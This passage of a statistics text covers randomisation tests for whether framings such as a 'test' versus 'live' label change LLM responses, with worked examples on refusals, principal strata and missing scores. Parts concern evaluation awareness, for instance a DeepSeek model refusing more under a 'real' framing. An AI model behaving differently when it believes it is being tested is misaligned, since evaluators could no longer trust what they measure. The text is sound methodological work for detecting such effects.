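This null is sharp because each answer determines the other. Any null of the form Yᵢ(test) = h(Yᵢ(live)) is also sharp if h is a one-to-one mapping that the evaluator fixes in advance. The null that a label adds exactly fifty words is one example.

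The evaluator recodes every answer as a verdict of "fine" or "not fine" and then runs the test as usual. Without the recoding, the result can be badly misleading. For example, a model that says yes to everything has the same rate of yes answers under both questions, so the raw comparison shows no difference, even though the model's verdict is always "fine" under one question and always "not fine" under the other.

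Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judge models opposite questions in four tasks, such as judging whether a text was toxic. They counted an item as inconsistent if the judge gave the same answer to both questions. The average inconsistency rate ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B.

After recoding, each inconsistent item is a discordant pair. Two yes answers count in one direction and two no answers in the other, so McNemar's test detects a general leaning towards yes or no, not inconsistency itself. Qwen 2.5 3B was inconsistent on 60% of items on average and leaned towards no by 18 percentage points. Llama 3.2 1B was inconsistent slightly more often, but leaned towards yes by only 0.2 points. McNemar's test on the pooled items would probably detect a problem in the Qwen model but miss the inconsistency in the Llama model.

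One inconsistent item refutes the null if the judge is deterministic, but a judge with random output will be inconsistent on some items even when the null is true. In that case, the evaluator can ask each question several times under each framing, calculate the difference in recoded answers between framings for each item, and use the sum of the squared differences as the statistic. Relabelling the runs within each item shows how large this sum would be by chance.

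*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a similar mapping for ethical dilemmas. Agreeing that someone "should" take an action counts as endorsing it, and so does disagreeing that they "should not". Two further wordings also mention the action's goal. Across 23 models and 39,975 decisions, the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates for the same dilemma averaged 0.52.

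Part of such a gap comes from chance. If a model endorses an action half the time under all four wordings, and each wording gets 30 independent runs, the expected gap is about 0.19. Elkins and Chun class a gap below 0.2 as robust, so a model could often fail to qualify even if the wording had no effect on it. A randomisation test accounts for this because the gaps after relabelling include the same chance variation.

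The mapping is also part of the null. A model might answer "disagree" to both "The doctor should report the colleague" and "The doctor should not report the colleague". These answers are consistent if reporting is optional, but the mapping would treat them as contradictory, and the test could reject the null as a result. A question that forces a choice between reporting and not reporting would make this less likely.

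### Options available under only one framing

Suppose the live framing offers two choices, X and Y, and the test framing also offers "ask for clarification". The evaluator tests the null hypothesis that the framing makes no run switch between X and Y. If a run asks for clarification under the test framing, this null doesn't determine whether it would have chosen X or Y under the live framing, so no mapping can recover that choice.

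The simplest solution is to offer all three options under both framings. If the experiment is already over, the evaluator can still get an exact test by considering the worst case. Let Uᵢ be the choice the model would make in slot i under the live framing. Under the null, the model either chooses Uᵢ or asks for clarification when slot i receives the test framing. The evaluator therefore knows Uᵢ for every slot except those where the model received the test framing and asked for clarification.

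As in the worst-case test of the weak null, the evaluator tries every way of filling in the missing values and reports the largest p-value. This is valid because, under the null, U does not depend on the labels. Suppose that nine of ten test runs choose X and one asks for clarification, while two of ten live runs choose X and eight choose Y. The one-sided p-value is 0.0027 if the missing choice is Y and 0.0004 if it is X, so the evaluator reports 0.0027.

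The problem is worse when one condition offers a list of options and the other asks for free text. Gringras compared these formats on matched questions. Measured safety was higher with free text, by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a model judge scored the free text, so the scoring method changed along with the format. Gringras notes that these gaps reflect the whole procedure, not a change in the model's underlying safety.

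Evaluators can also remove answer options unintentionally. One of the scaffolds divided each question into smaller tasks and usually left the answer options out of them. This scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average across four benchmarks.

### When one category takes from the others

Even when both framings offer the same options, the options' shares cannot change independently, because they add up to 100%. If a framing makes a model ask for clarification more often, for example, the model must choose at least one other option less often.

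| | Chooses X | Chooses Y | Asks for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the framing | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With the framing, draws equally from both | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| With the framing, draws only from Y | 50% | 30% | 20% |

In the middle row, the framing makes X less common but leaves the ratio of X to Y at 1:1. With a thousand runs under each framing, a test for "chooses X" would reject its null about 99% of the time. That rejection is correct, because the framing does stop some runs from choosing X. But the framing does not favour Y over X, since a test for "chooses Y" would find the same fall. In the bottom row, the share choosing X is unchanged, but the ratio of X to Y is now 5:3.

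The null that the ratio stays the same is not sharp, because it does not specify which runs would switch to clarification. Comparing X with Y only among the runs that chose one of them does not solve this, because the framing affects which runs remain. The worst-case method can test the stricter null that no run switches between X and Y. With 100 runs in each of the top two rows, the 20 missing choices could be ten X and ten Y, which would make both groups 50–50. The largest two-sided p-value is therefore 1.

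*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found such a shift in one DeepSeek model, using 2,587 requests framed as either real or hypothetical.

| Response | Real | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| Soft refusal | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Compliance | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Ambiguous | 72.1% | 77.6% |

Under the hypothetical framing, hard refusals fell, ambiguous responses rose by almost as much, and compliance hardly changed. Someone who saw only the fall in hard refusals might conclude that the framing made the model much more compliant. Reporting every category would prevent this mistake and show that the scorer could not clearly classify most of the responses.

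### Searching for the affected feature

An evaluator may suspect that a framing changes the responses without knowing how. It is not valid to look at the labelled responses, choose a feature that differs, and then test it as if it had been chosen in advance. In an extreme case, suppose there are six test responses and six live ones, all worded differently. A rule that scores those six test texts 1 and all other texts 0 separates the groups perfectly and gives a p-value of 1/924, whether or not the label has any effect.

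#### A fixed list of features

The evaluator can choose the features in advance, such as refusal, length and the presence of a warning, and correct for the number of tests. With twenty features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, as it was for SPECFORM's twenty tests. A yes-or-no feature that differs in only eight pairs cannot be significant at that threshold, because its one-sided p-value is at least 1/256, or 0.0039.

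A less strict correction puts the features' statistics on a comparable scale and uses the largest, as in the earlier search across topics. The threshold is the value that this largest statistic exceeds in at most 5% of relabellings. It is lower when several features nearly always change together than when they vary separately.

This method also identifies which features changed. Features that the label does not affect have the same scores under every assignment, so the chance that any of them exceeds a threshold based on those features alone is at most 5%. Including the other features can only raise the threshold, so the chance of naming any unaffected feature is still at most 5%, however strongly the label affects the rest. For the same reason, an evaluator who searches across topics can name any topic whose statistic exceeds the threshold.

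#### Splitting the sample

A fixed list of features can miss an unexpected change. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, instead ask whether a language model can predict a text's group from its content.

1. Divide the texts at random into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Give the language model the training texts with their labels and the held-out texts without labels, and ask it to guess the missing labels.
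3. Compare its accuracy with that of a trivial guess, such as always choosing the more common label.
4. Shuffle the held-out labels many times, keep the guesses fixed, and calculate a Monte Carlo p-value for the improvement in accuracy.

The test is valid for any method of guessing because the guesses cannot depend on the held-out labels. The language model makes its guesses only once. In a paired experiment, the evaluator should split the sample by request and swap labels within pairs, so that the shuffles match the experiment's design.

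Modarressi and colleagues tried this on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one team member had labelled by whether they matched that person's research interests. They held out half the abstracts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed 86% of the held-out labels correctly, compared with 71% for always guessing "not interesting". None of 10,000 shuffles gave as large an improvement. Nobody assigned the abstracts to groups at random, so this was a quasi-randomisation test, and its result is not evidence of a causal effect.

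Successful guessing does not reveal what differs. In a framing experiment, the guesses could succeed just because responses to the test label mention a test. In a further stage, the language model therefore reads the labelled training texts and proposes themes, each with a scoring scale. The researchers can drop or edit themes until they look at the held-out data. A person then scores the held-out texts before seeing their labels, and the researchers compare the two groups.

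Human scoring is there to catch errors in what the machine measures. If the theme is "talks about cars", a language model might also count texts about boats. Sample splitting would ensure a valid test of the machine's scores, but the difference could be about boats. To save effort, people can score a random subset of the held-out texts, and the researchers then estimate the difference as

(difference in machine scores) − (difference in the machine's average error on the subset).

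Suppose the machine finds warnings 12 percentage points more often under the test label, but the subset of texts that people scored shows that it overcounts them by 9 points more under that label. The corrected difference is then 3 points. This estimate is unbiased, but its confidence interval relies on a large sample. For an exact test, the evaluator can relabel only the texts that people scored.

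Modarressi and colleagues also measure how much of the difference the themes explain. They divide the improvement in accuracy from the themes alone by the improvement from the full text. If 83% of guesses based on the themes had been correct in their example, the ratio would have been 12/15, or 80%.

#### Refitting after every relabelling

Splitting leaves fewer responses for the test. To use all of them, the evaluator can repeat the entire search, including any classifier training, after every relabelling. The test statistic is the performance of the best rule the search finds.

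In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) consider a set of rules that each score responses between 0 and 1. They call the rule with the largest difference in average score between the two conditions the *maximally contrasting feature*. They designed their estimator for observational studies, but an evaluator could use this largest difference as the statistic in a randomisation test.

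The evaluator has to limit the set of rules. With six different texts under each label and no limit on the rules, some rule separates the groups perfectly after every relabelling. The statistic is then always 1, and so is the p-value. A smaller set, such as weighted sums of a few measured properties, gives the test a chance to detect a real difference.

Refitting a simple classifier takes little compute, but a language model would have to propose themes a thousand times for 999 relabellings. With sample splitting it proposes them only once, so splitting is usually more practical for language models.

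## When the framing changes whether the model answers

Many evaluations leave out refusals and compare only the answers. *GYROval*, for example, excludes refusals and any reply that its software cannot read as a choice between two options. Leaving out refusals is harmless if the framing does not affect them. If it does, the remaining answers under the two framings come from different kinds of run, so their scores can differ even if the framing changed no score.

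Leaving out unanswered questions can also make a gap in scores too small. Marcuzzi and colleagues calculate accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from answered questions only. When about 30% of the words contained errors, one Llama model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.2%. If the errors also stopped the model from giving a final answer to some harder questions, marking those questions wrong would make the fall larger.

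### Scores of 2 and 8

Suppose an evaluator sends each of 40 requests once under the test label and once under the live label, and scores the answers from 0 to 10. Half of the answers the model might write to each request would score 2, and half would score 8. The test label turns every answer that would have scored 8 into a refusal and changes nothing else.

| Score the test run would get | Score the live run would get | Recorded under test | Recorded under live | Expected pairs |
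|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | Refusal | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | Refusal | 8 | 10 |

The evaluator drops the 20 pairs that contain a refusal. Of the 20 that remain, ten differ, and the test run has the lower score in all ten. The two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002. The number of differing pairs varies between experiments, but 96% of the time it is at least six, which is enough to reject the null at the 5% level. The evaluator would conclude that the test label lowers scores by three points on average, although the label did not change the score of any answer the model gave under it.

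Pairing the runs does not help, because two runs of the same request can produce different answers. Pairing would help if each request always produced the same answer. The model would then refuse the requests that score 8 in their test runs, those pairs would drop out, and the remaining pairs would all score 2 under both labels.

### Principal strata

A null about scores differs from one about refusals, because a refusal may not have a score. Let Aᵢ(z) be 1 if the model answers in slot i under label z and 0 if it refuses, and let Yᵢ(z) be the score of the answer, if there is one. The null that the label has no effect on answers given under both framings is

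Yᵢ(test) = Yᵢ(live) for every slot i with Aᵢ(test) = Aᵢ(live) = 1.

This null is true in the example, but it is not sharp. If a live run scores 8, the same slot under the test label would have given either an 8 or a refusal, and the null does not determine which. If the model refuses a test run, the same slot under the live label could have given a refusal or an answer with any score.

*Principal strata* are groups of units defined by what each unit would do under both conditions. Frangakis and Rubin introduced them in 2002. With two labels, and a model that either answers or refuses under each, there are four strata.

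| Stratum | Under the test label | Under the live label | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered | Answers | Answers | Slots that would score 2 |
| Answered only under live | Refuses | Answers | Slots that would score 8 |
| Answered only under test | Answers | Refuses | None |
| Never answered | Refuses | Refuses | None |

A slot's stratum does not depend on the label it receives, so an evaluator who knew the strata could run an ordinary randomisation test on the always-answered slots. But the evaluator sees each slot under only one label. The answers under the test label come from the first and third strata, and the answers under the live label come from the first and second. Comparing the answers therefore compares two populations of slots, and the difference need not be a causal effect in either. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) makes the same point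 about comparing survivors in trials where some patients die.

Random assignment shows how often the model refuses under each label, but not how much the refusals overlap. If the model refuses in half the slots under each label, it might refuse in the same slots under both, or it might refuse in every slot under exactly one label.

Even a large sample would not show whether the null holds in the example. Suppose the test label instead makes the model refuse half the time, whatever it would have written, and lowers every 8 to a 2. The evaluator would again see refusals and 2s in equal numbers under the test label, and 2s and 8s in equal numbers under the live label. The null is now false, but the data have the same distribution as before. No valid test can detect this effect more often than it falsely rejects the null in the original example.

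### Filling in the missing scores

Heng, Zhang and Feng (2023), in *Design-Based Causal Inference with Missing Outcomes*, treat a missing outcome as a value that exists but that nobody recorded, such as an answer a participant left off a survey. They prove that a randomisation test can still be exact if the treatment affects whether an outcome is missing only by affecting the outcome itself. In symbols,

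M = η(X, U, Y),

where M records which outcomes are missing, Y contains the true outcomes, and X and U are the recorded and unrecorded characteristics of the units before treatment. The function η can be anything and the evaluator does not need to know it. A unit's outcome can affect whether that outcome is missing, and can even affect whether other units' outcomes are missing. But the assignment Z does not appear in the formula, so a treatment that leaves every outcome unchanged must also leave every gap unchanged.

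Some gaps in a language model's data could meet this condition. Suppose a separate filter checks each finished answer without the prompt and blocks the harmful ones. If the framing does not change the answers, the filter blocks the same ones under either label. The condition fails if the model refuses because it has read the test label, as in the example, where the label causes refusals without changing the score of any answer the model would have written. Heng and colleagues warn that the condition is especially likely to fail in unblinded trials, because participants who know their treatment may decide not to respond. The same concern applies to a model, which always sees its framing as part of the prompt.

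Their procedure fills in the missing scores again after every relabelling.

1. Fill in the missing scores, using the labels, the recorded scores and any characteristics of the requests. Calculate the test statistic.
2. Redraw the labels using the mechanism that produced the real ones.
3. Discard the filled-in scores, fill them in afresh using the new labels, and recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat many times and compare the results with the real statistic.

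Any method of filling in missing scores is valid, though a better one gives more power. Under the null and the missingness condition, each slot's recorded score or gap is the same under every assignment. The whole calculation is therefore a fixed function of the labels, and the usual proof of exactness applies.

They illustrate the procedure with four units. If the units are runs, slot 1 scores 1, slot 2 scores 0, and the scores of slots 3 and 4 are missing. Slots 1 and 3 have the test label. The evaluator fills in each missing score with the average of the known scores that have the same label, or with 0.5 if there are none. The statistic is the total score of the two test runs. The last column shows what happens if the evaluator instead keeps the first set of filled-in scores throughout.

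| Slots with the test label | Total when refilled each time | Total when filled in once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (real assignment) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

Refilling gives a one-sided p-value of 2/6. Filling in once gives 1/6, which is too small because the filled-in scores already reflect the real labels and make the two groups look more different than they are. The evaluator would also have reported 1/6 if slots 1 and 4 had received the test label, so a p-value of 1/6 would occur in two of the six assignments even though the label has no effect. In Heng and colleagues' simulations with half the outcomes missing, tests that filled in once rejected a true null well over 5% of the time. Tests that refilled did not do so with either 50 or 1,000 units.

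An evaluator cannot confirm the missingness condition from the data, because whether a score is missing may depend on the score itself. If refusal rates clearly differ between the labels, either the framing changes scores or the condition is false, and the data do not show which. Estimating the size of an effect requires the stronger condition that the framing does not affect which scores are missing.

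Filling in scores is therefore a weak check on an analysis that drops refusals. *GYROval* includes such a check, which replaces each excluded response with the item's most common one. If the evaluator in the example gave every refusal a 2, the most common score overall, all 40 test runs would score 2 and half the live runs would score 8. Twenty pairs would differ, all in the same direction, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.000002. This would lead to the same wrong conclusion as dropping the refusals.

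### Counting a refusal as an outcome

The evaluator can avoid the problem of missing scores by treating "refusal" as an outcome alongside the scores. The null that the label changes no outcome is then sharp. It is a joint null, because it rules out any effect on refusals as well as on scores.

The calculation that gave a p-value of 0.002 is a valid test of this joint null. If the label changed neither refusals nor scores, relabelling would leave the same 20 pairs in the comparison, and each of the ten differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The evaluator correctly rejects the joint null, which is false in the example, and errs only in attributing the result to the scores.

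A separate test of refusals detects the real effect. On average, the model refuses 20 test runs and no live runs, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.000002. Sudijono and colleagues showed that this paired test is also valid for the average effect on refusals over the runs made.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting refusal rates alongside the scores of completed answers. They studied audits of bias against people with mental illness, using prompts that differed only in details such as whether the person was American or North Korean. One set asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to the person, and the other asked what action to take. Of the three models that returned output, only Llama 3.1 refused any prompts.

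| Prompts | Refusals, North Korean | Refusals, American | Ratio | Answers left, North Korean | Answers left, American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 | 17 | 40 |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 | 2 | 27 |

An audit that drops refusals would therefore have only two answers for assessing Llama's recommended actions for North Koreans, and would miss the largest difference in how the model treats the two groups.

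Passing the refusals to an ordinary scorer does not fix this. Kashif and colleagues tried seven scorers, and none identified the gap in refusals. The word list Bias-Lexicon scored almost all refusals as unbiased, so including them made the group that Llama refused more often look better. On the first set of prompts, the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores fell from 2.16 to 1.95. Another word list, HurtLex, flagged every refusal, but mainly because the list contains "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t".

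Counting refusals also requires a reliable rule for recognising them. Kashif and colleagues' original rule matched phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. Among responses to North Korean prompts, it missed twenty refusals that used a curly apostrophe, which would have reduced the ratio for the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. They suggest a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer, because these followed a different pattern from refusals.

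#### Ranking refusals among the scores

If the evaluator can rank refusals relative to the scores, one test can cover both answers and refusals. Rosenbaum (2006), in *Comment*, proposes this approach for medical trials that measure quality of life in patients who may die. In his simulated trial, 16 of 325 treated patients and 111 of 325 controls died. Among the survivors, 66 treated patients and no controls scored below 3.5, so comparing survivors alone makes the treatment look harmful. Rosenbaum ranks death below every quality-of-life score. The median for the treated group is then 4.19, and with 95% confidence it would have been between 3.81 and 4.16 without the treatment.

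The conclusion can depend on the ranking. For a patient who would rather die than live with a score below 3.5, the treatment still improves the median outcome but worsens the outcome an eighth of the way up the ranking. Rosenbaum suggests repeating the analysis for different preferences, since no one can tell from the trial which is right.

Ranking matters even more in the example with scores of 2 and 8. The table shows the expected number of pairs in which each label has the higher outcome, and the p-value from a test that uses only the direction of each difference.

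| Rank of a refusal | Test higher | Live higher | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 30 | 0.000000002 |
| Between 2 and 8 | 10 | 20 | 0.099 |
| Above 8 | 20 | 10 | 0.099 |

If the scores measure how harmful the responses are, a refusal should rank lowest, and the test label clearly makes responses less harmful. If they measure caution, a refusal may rank highest, and the difference has the opposite sign. If they measure the quality of medical advice, a refusal may rank between a dangerous answer and a good one. In every case, the p-value is exact for the joint null, provided the evaluator chooses the ranking before seeing the results.

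### The worst case over unseen refusals

To test only the scores of always-answered slots, an evaluator can consider every set of slots that could be the always-answered ones. Nolen and Hudgens developed an exact test of this kind in *Randomization-Based Inference within Principal Strata* (2011). One of their examples is a vaccine trial to test whether infections are milder in vaccinated people. The fair comparison is among people who would catch the infection whether or not they were vaccinated.

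Nolen and Hudgens assume *monotonicity*, meaning that the vaccine causes no infections. Every infected person in the vaccine group would therefore have been infected even without the vaccine, but the vaccine would have protected some of the infected people in the control group. For a framing, the corresponding assumption is that the model never answers under the test label when it would have refused under the live label. All the answers under the test label then come from always-answered slots, but some answers under the live label may not.

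The simplest method is to compute the p-value for every possible set of always-answered slots and report the largest, as in the worst-case test of the weak null. Nolen and Hudgens note that this method would almost never reject, because the set might include only one answer from the control condition. They therefore use the random assignment to limit how many answers could be missing from the other group.

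Their test is for unpaired experiments, but the same idea works for paired runs. Suppose the model refuses two of 40 test runs and no live runs. Among the other 38 pairs, the live run scores higher in 20, the test run scores higher in 2, and the scores are equal in 16. Ignoring the refusals gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0001.

1. Limit the number of slots that the model would answer only under the live label. If there were twelve, the chance that two or fewer received the test label would be 79/4,096, or 1.9%. With eleven, it would be 3.3%. The evaluator can therefore be 97.5% confident that there are at most eleven.
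2. If the two refusals are among the eleven, at most nine such slots are among the live answers.
3. Remove nine of the 20 pairs in which the live run scored higher. This leaves a split of eleven to two and a two-sided p-value of 0.022.
4. Add 0.025 for the chance that the limit is wrong. The final p-value is 0.047.

If monotonicity holds, the test label therefore lowers scores in some always-answered slots. In the example with scores of 2 and 8, there are 20 refusals under the test label, so all ten differing pairs could be ones that the label would have affected. Removing them leaves nothing to test, so the p-value is 1. This is correct because the label changed no scores.

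Loh and Richardson's *A finite population test of the sharp null hypothesis for Compliers* builds on the method to test for effects among people who take a treatment if and only if the experimenter assigns it to them. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes monotonicity for telecare, which is unlikely to shorten anyone's life. Monotonicity is harder to defend for a test label, which might plausibly make a model refuse more requests overall but answer a few it would otherwise refuse, for example because it treats a dangerous question as an exercise. More refusals under the live label than under the test label would be evidence against monotonicity, but the data cannot confirm that it holds.

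### Requests that the model never refuses

The evaluator can also try to avoid refusals by making preliminary runs under both labels and keeping only the requests that the model always answered. If the model would never refuse these requests under either label, the null for the scores is sharp.

Thirty preliminary runs are too few to establish this. A request with no refusals in 30 runs could still have a refusal probability as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. Choosing requests because they had no refusals makes the problem worse. If the test label caused refusals 5% of the time on each of 1,000 requests, about 215 of them would still have no refusals in 30 runs under that label.

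A second set of preliminary runs, on the chosen requests only, can limit the remaining error. Suppose the test label causes a refusal on request i with probability δᵢ and has no other effect. As with the earlier bound for slight changes in refusal, a 5% test with one pair of runs per request rejects with probability at most

0.05 + Σδᵢ.

If all 40 chosen requests have no refusals in 30 new runs each under the test label, the sum of their refusal probabilities under that label is below 0.10 with 95% confidence, so the bound on the error rate is about 15%. With 300 runs each, the bound falls to about 6%. The real error rate may be much lower. But the result covers only requests that the model reliably answers, and an evaluator may care more about the borderline ones.

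The table compares the methods using the example with scores of 2 and 8.

| Method | Null hypothesis: the label changes… | Extra assumption | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | no refusals and no scores | None | 0.002 |
| Compare refusals only | no refusals | None | 0.000002 |
| Rank refusals below all scores | no refusals and no scores | None | 0.000000002 |
| Refill missing scores | no scores | The label affects refusals only by changing scores | Below 0.001 |
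| Worst case | no scores in always-answered slots | The label never causes an answer | 1 |
| Choose requests the model always answers | no scores on those requests | The model never refuses them | No request qualifies |

The last three methods test only the scores, and each needs an assumption that random assignment cannot guarantee. In the example, refilling relies on a false assumption, so the small p-value it gives is misleading.

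### A voting game with unanswered runs

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if less than half the population chooses B. Scenario A begins by stating that choosing A guarantees survival. Scenario B describes the same rules but emphasises that everyone survives if most people choose B. Each model answered each scenario 20 times, giving 1,640 responses per scenario.

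Wang and Zhang classed a response as non-compliant if it did not clearly choose an option. This category includes refusals and ambiguous or irrelevant replies.

| | Chose A | Chose B | Non-compliant | B, share of all responses | B, share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 1,472 | 70 | 98 | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Scenario B | 346 | 1,128 | 166 | 68.8% | 76.5% |

Dropping the non-compliant responses raises the difference between the scenarios from 64.5 to 72.0 percentage points. Wang and Zhang report the smaller figure. Their significance tests compare B with all other responses, including non-compliant ones, so they use every response.

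The 72-point figure compares different sets of runs, but selection cannot explain it. If the observed rates are accurate, at most 98 + 166 = 264 of every 1,640 slots would be non-compliant in at least one scenario, so at least 1,376 would yield a choice in both. Among these slots, B's share would be at most 5.1% in scenario A, even if they included all 70 choices of B, and at least 74.9% in scenario B, even if they included all 346 choices of A. The framing therefore raises B's share by at least 69.8 points among slots that would yield a choice in both scenarios. A similar calculation gives a maximum of 82.0 points. Neither limit requires monotonicity, but both ignore sampling error.

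The treatment of non-compliance matters more for comparisons between families of models.

| Family | Non-compliant, scenario A | Non-compliant, scenario B | Rise in B, all responses | Rise in B, choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 of 140 | 0 of 140 | 85.0 points | 85.0 points |
| Kimi | 9 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 80.0 points | 98.0 points |
| Claude | 70 of 280 | 80 of 280 | 71.4 points | 100.0 points |
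| GLM | 1 of 160 | 34 of 160 | 41.9 points | 54.3 points |

Llama models appear more sensitive to the framing than Claude models when every response counts, but less sensitive when only clear choices count. Claude models never chose B in scenario A and never chose A in scenario B, but more than a quarter of their responses made no clear choice. The framing also seems to affect whether GLM models choose at all, since non-compliant responses rose from 1 to 34.

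Wang and Zhang ran the two scenarios separately and do not report assigning them at random, so drift could also have contributed to the rise in GLM's non-compliance. An AI checker, gpt-5.4-mini, classified replies that simpler rules could not, and if it classified ambiguous replies differently in the two scenarios, that would also affect the counts.
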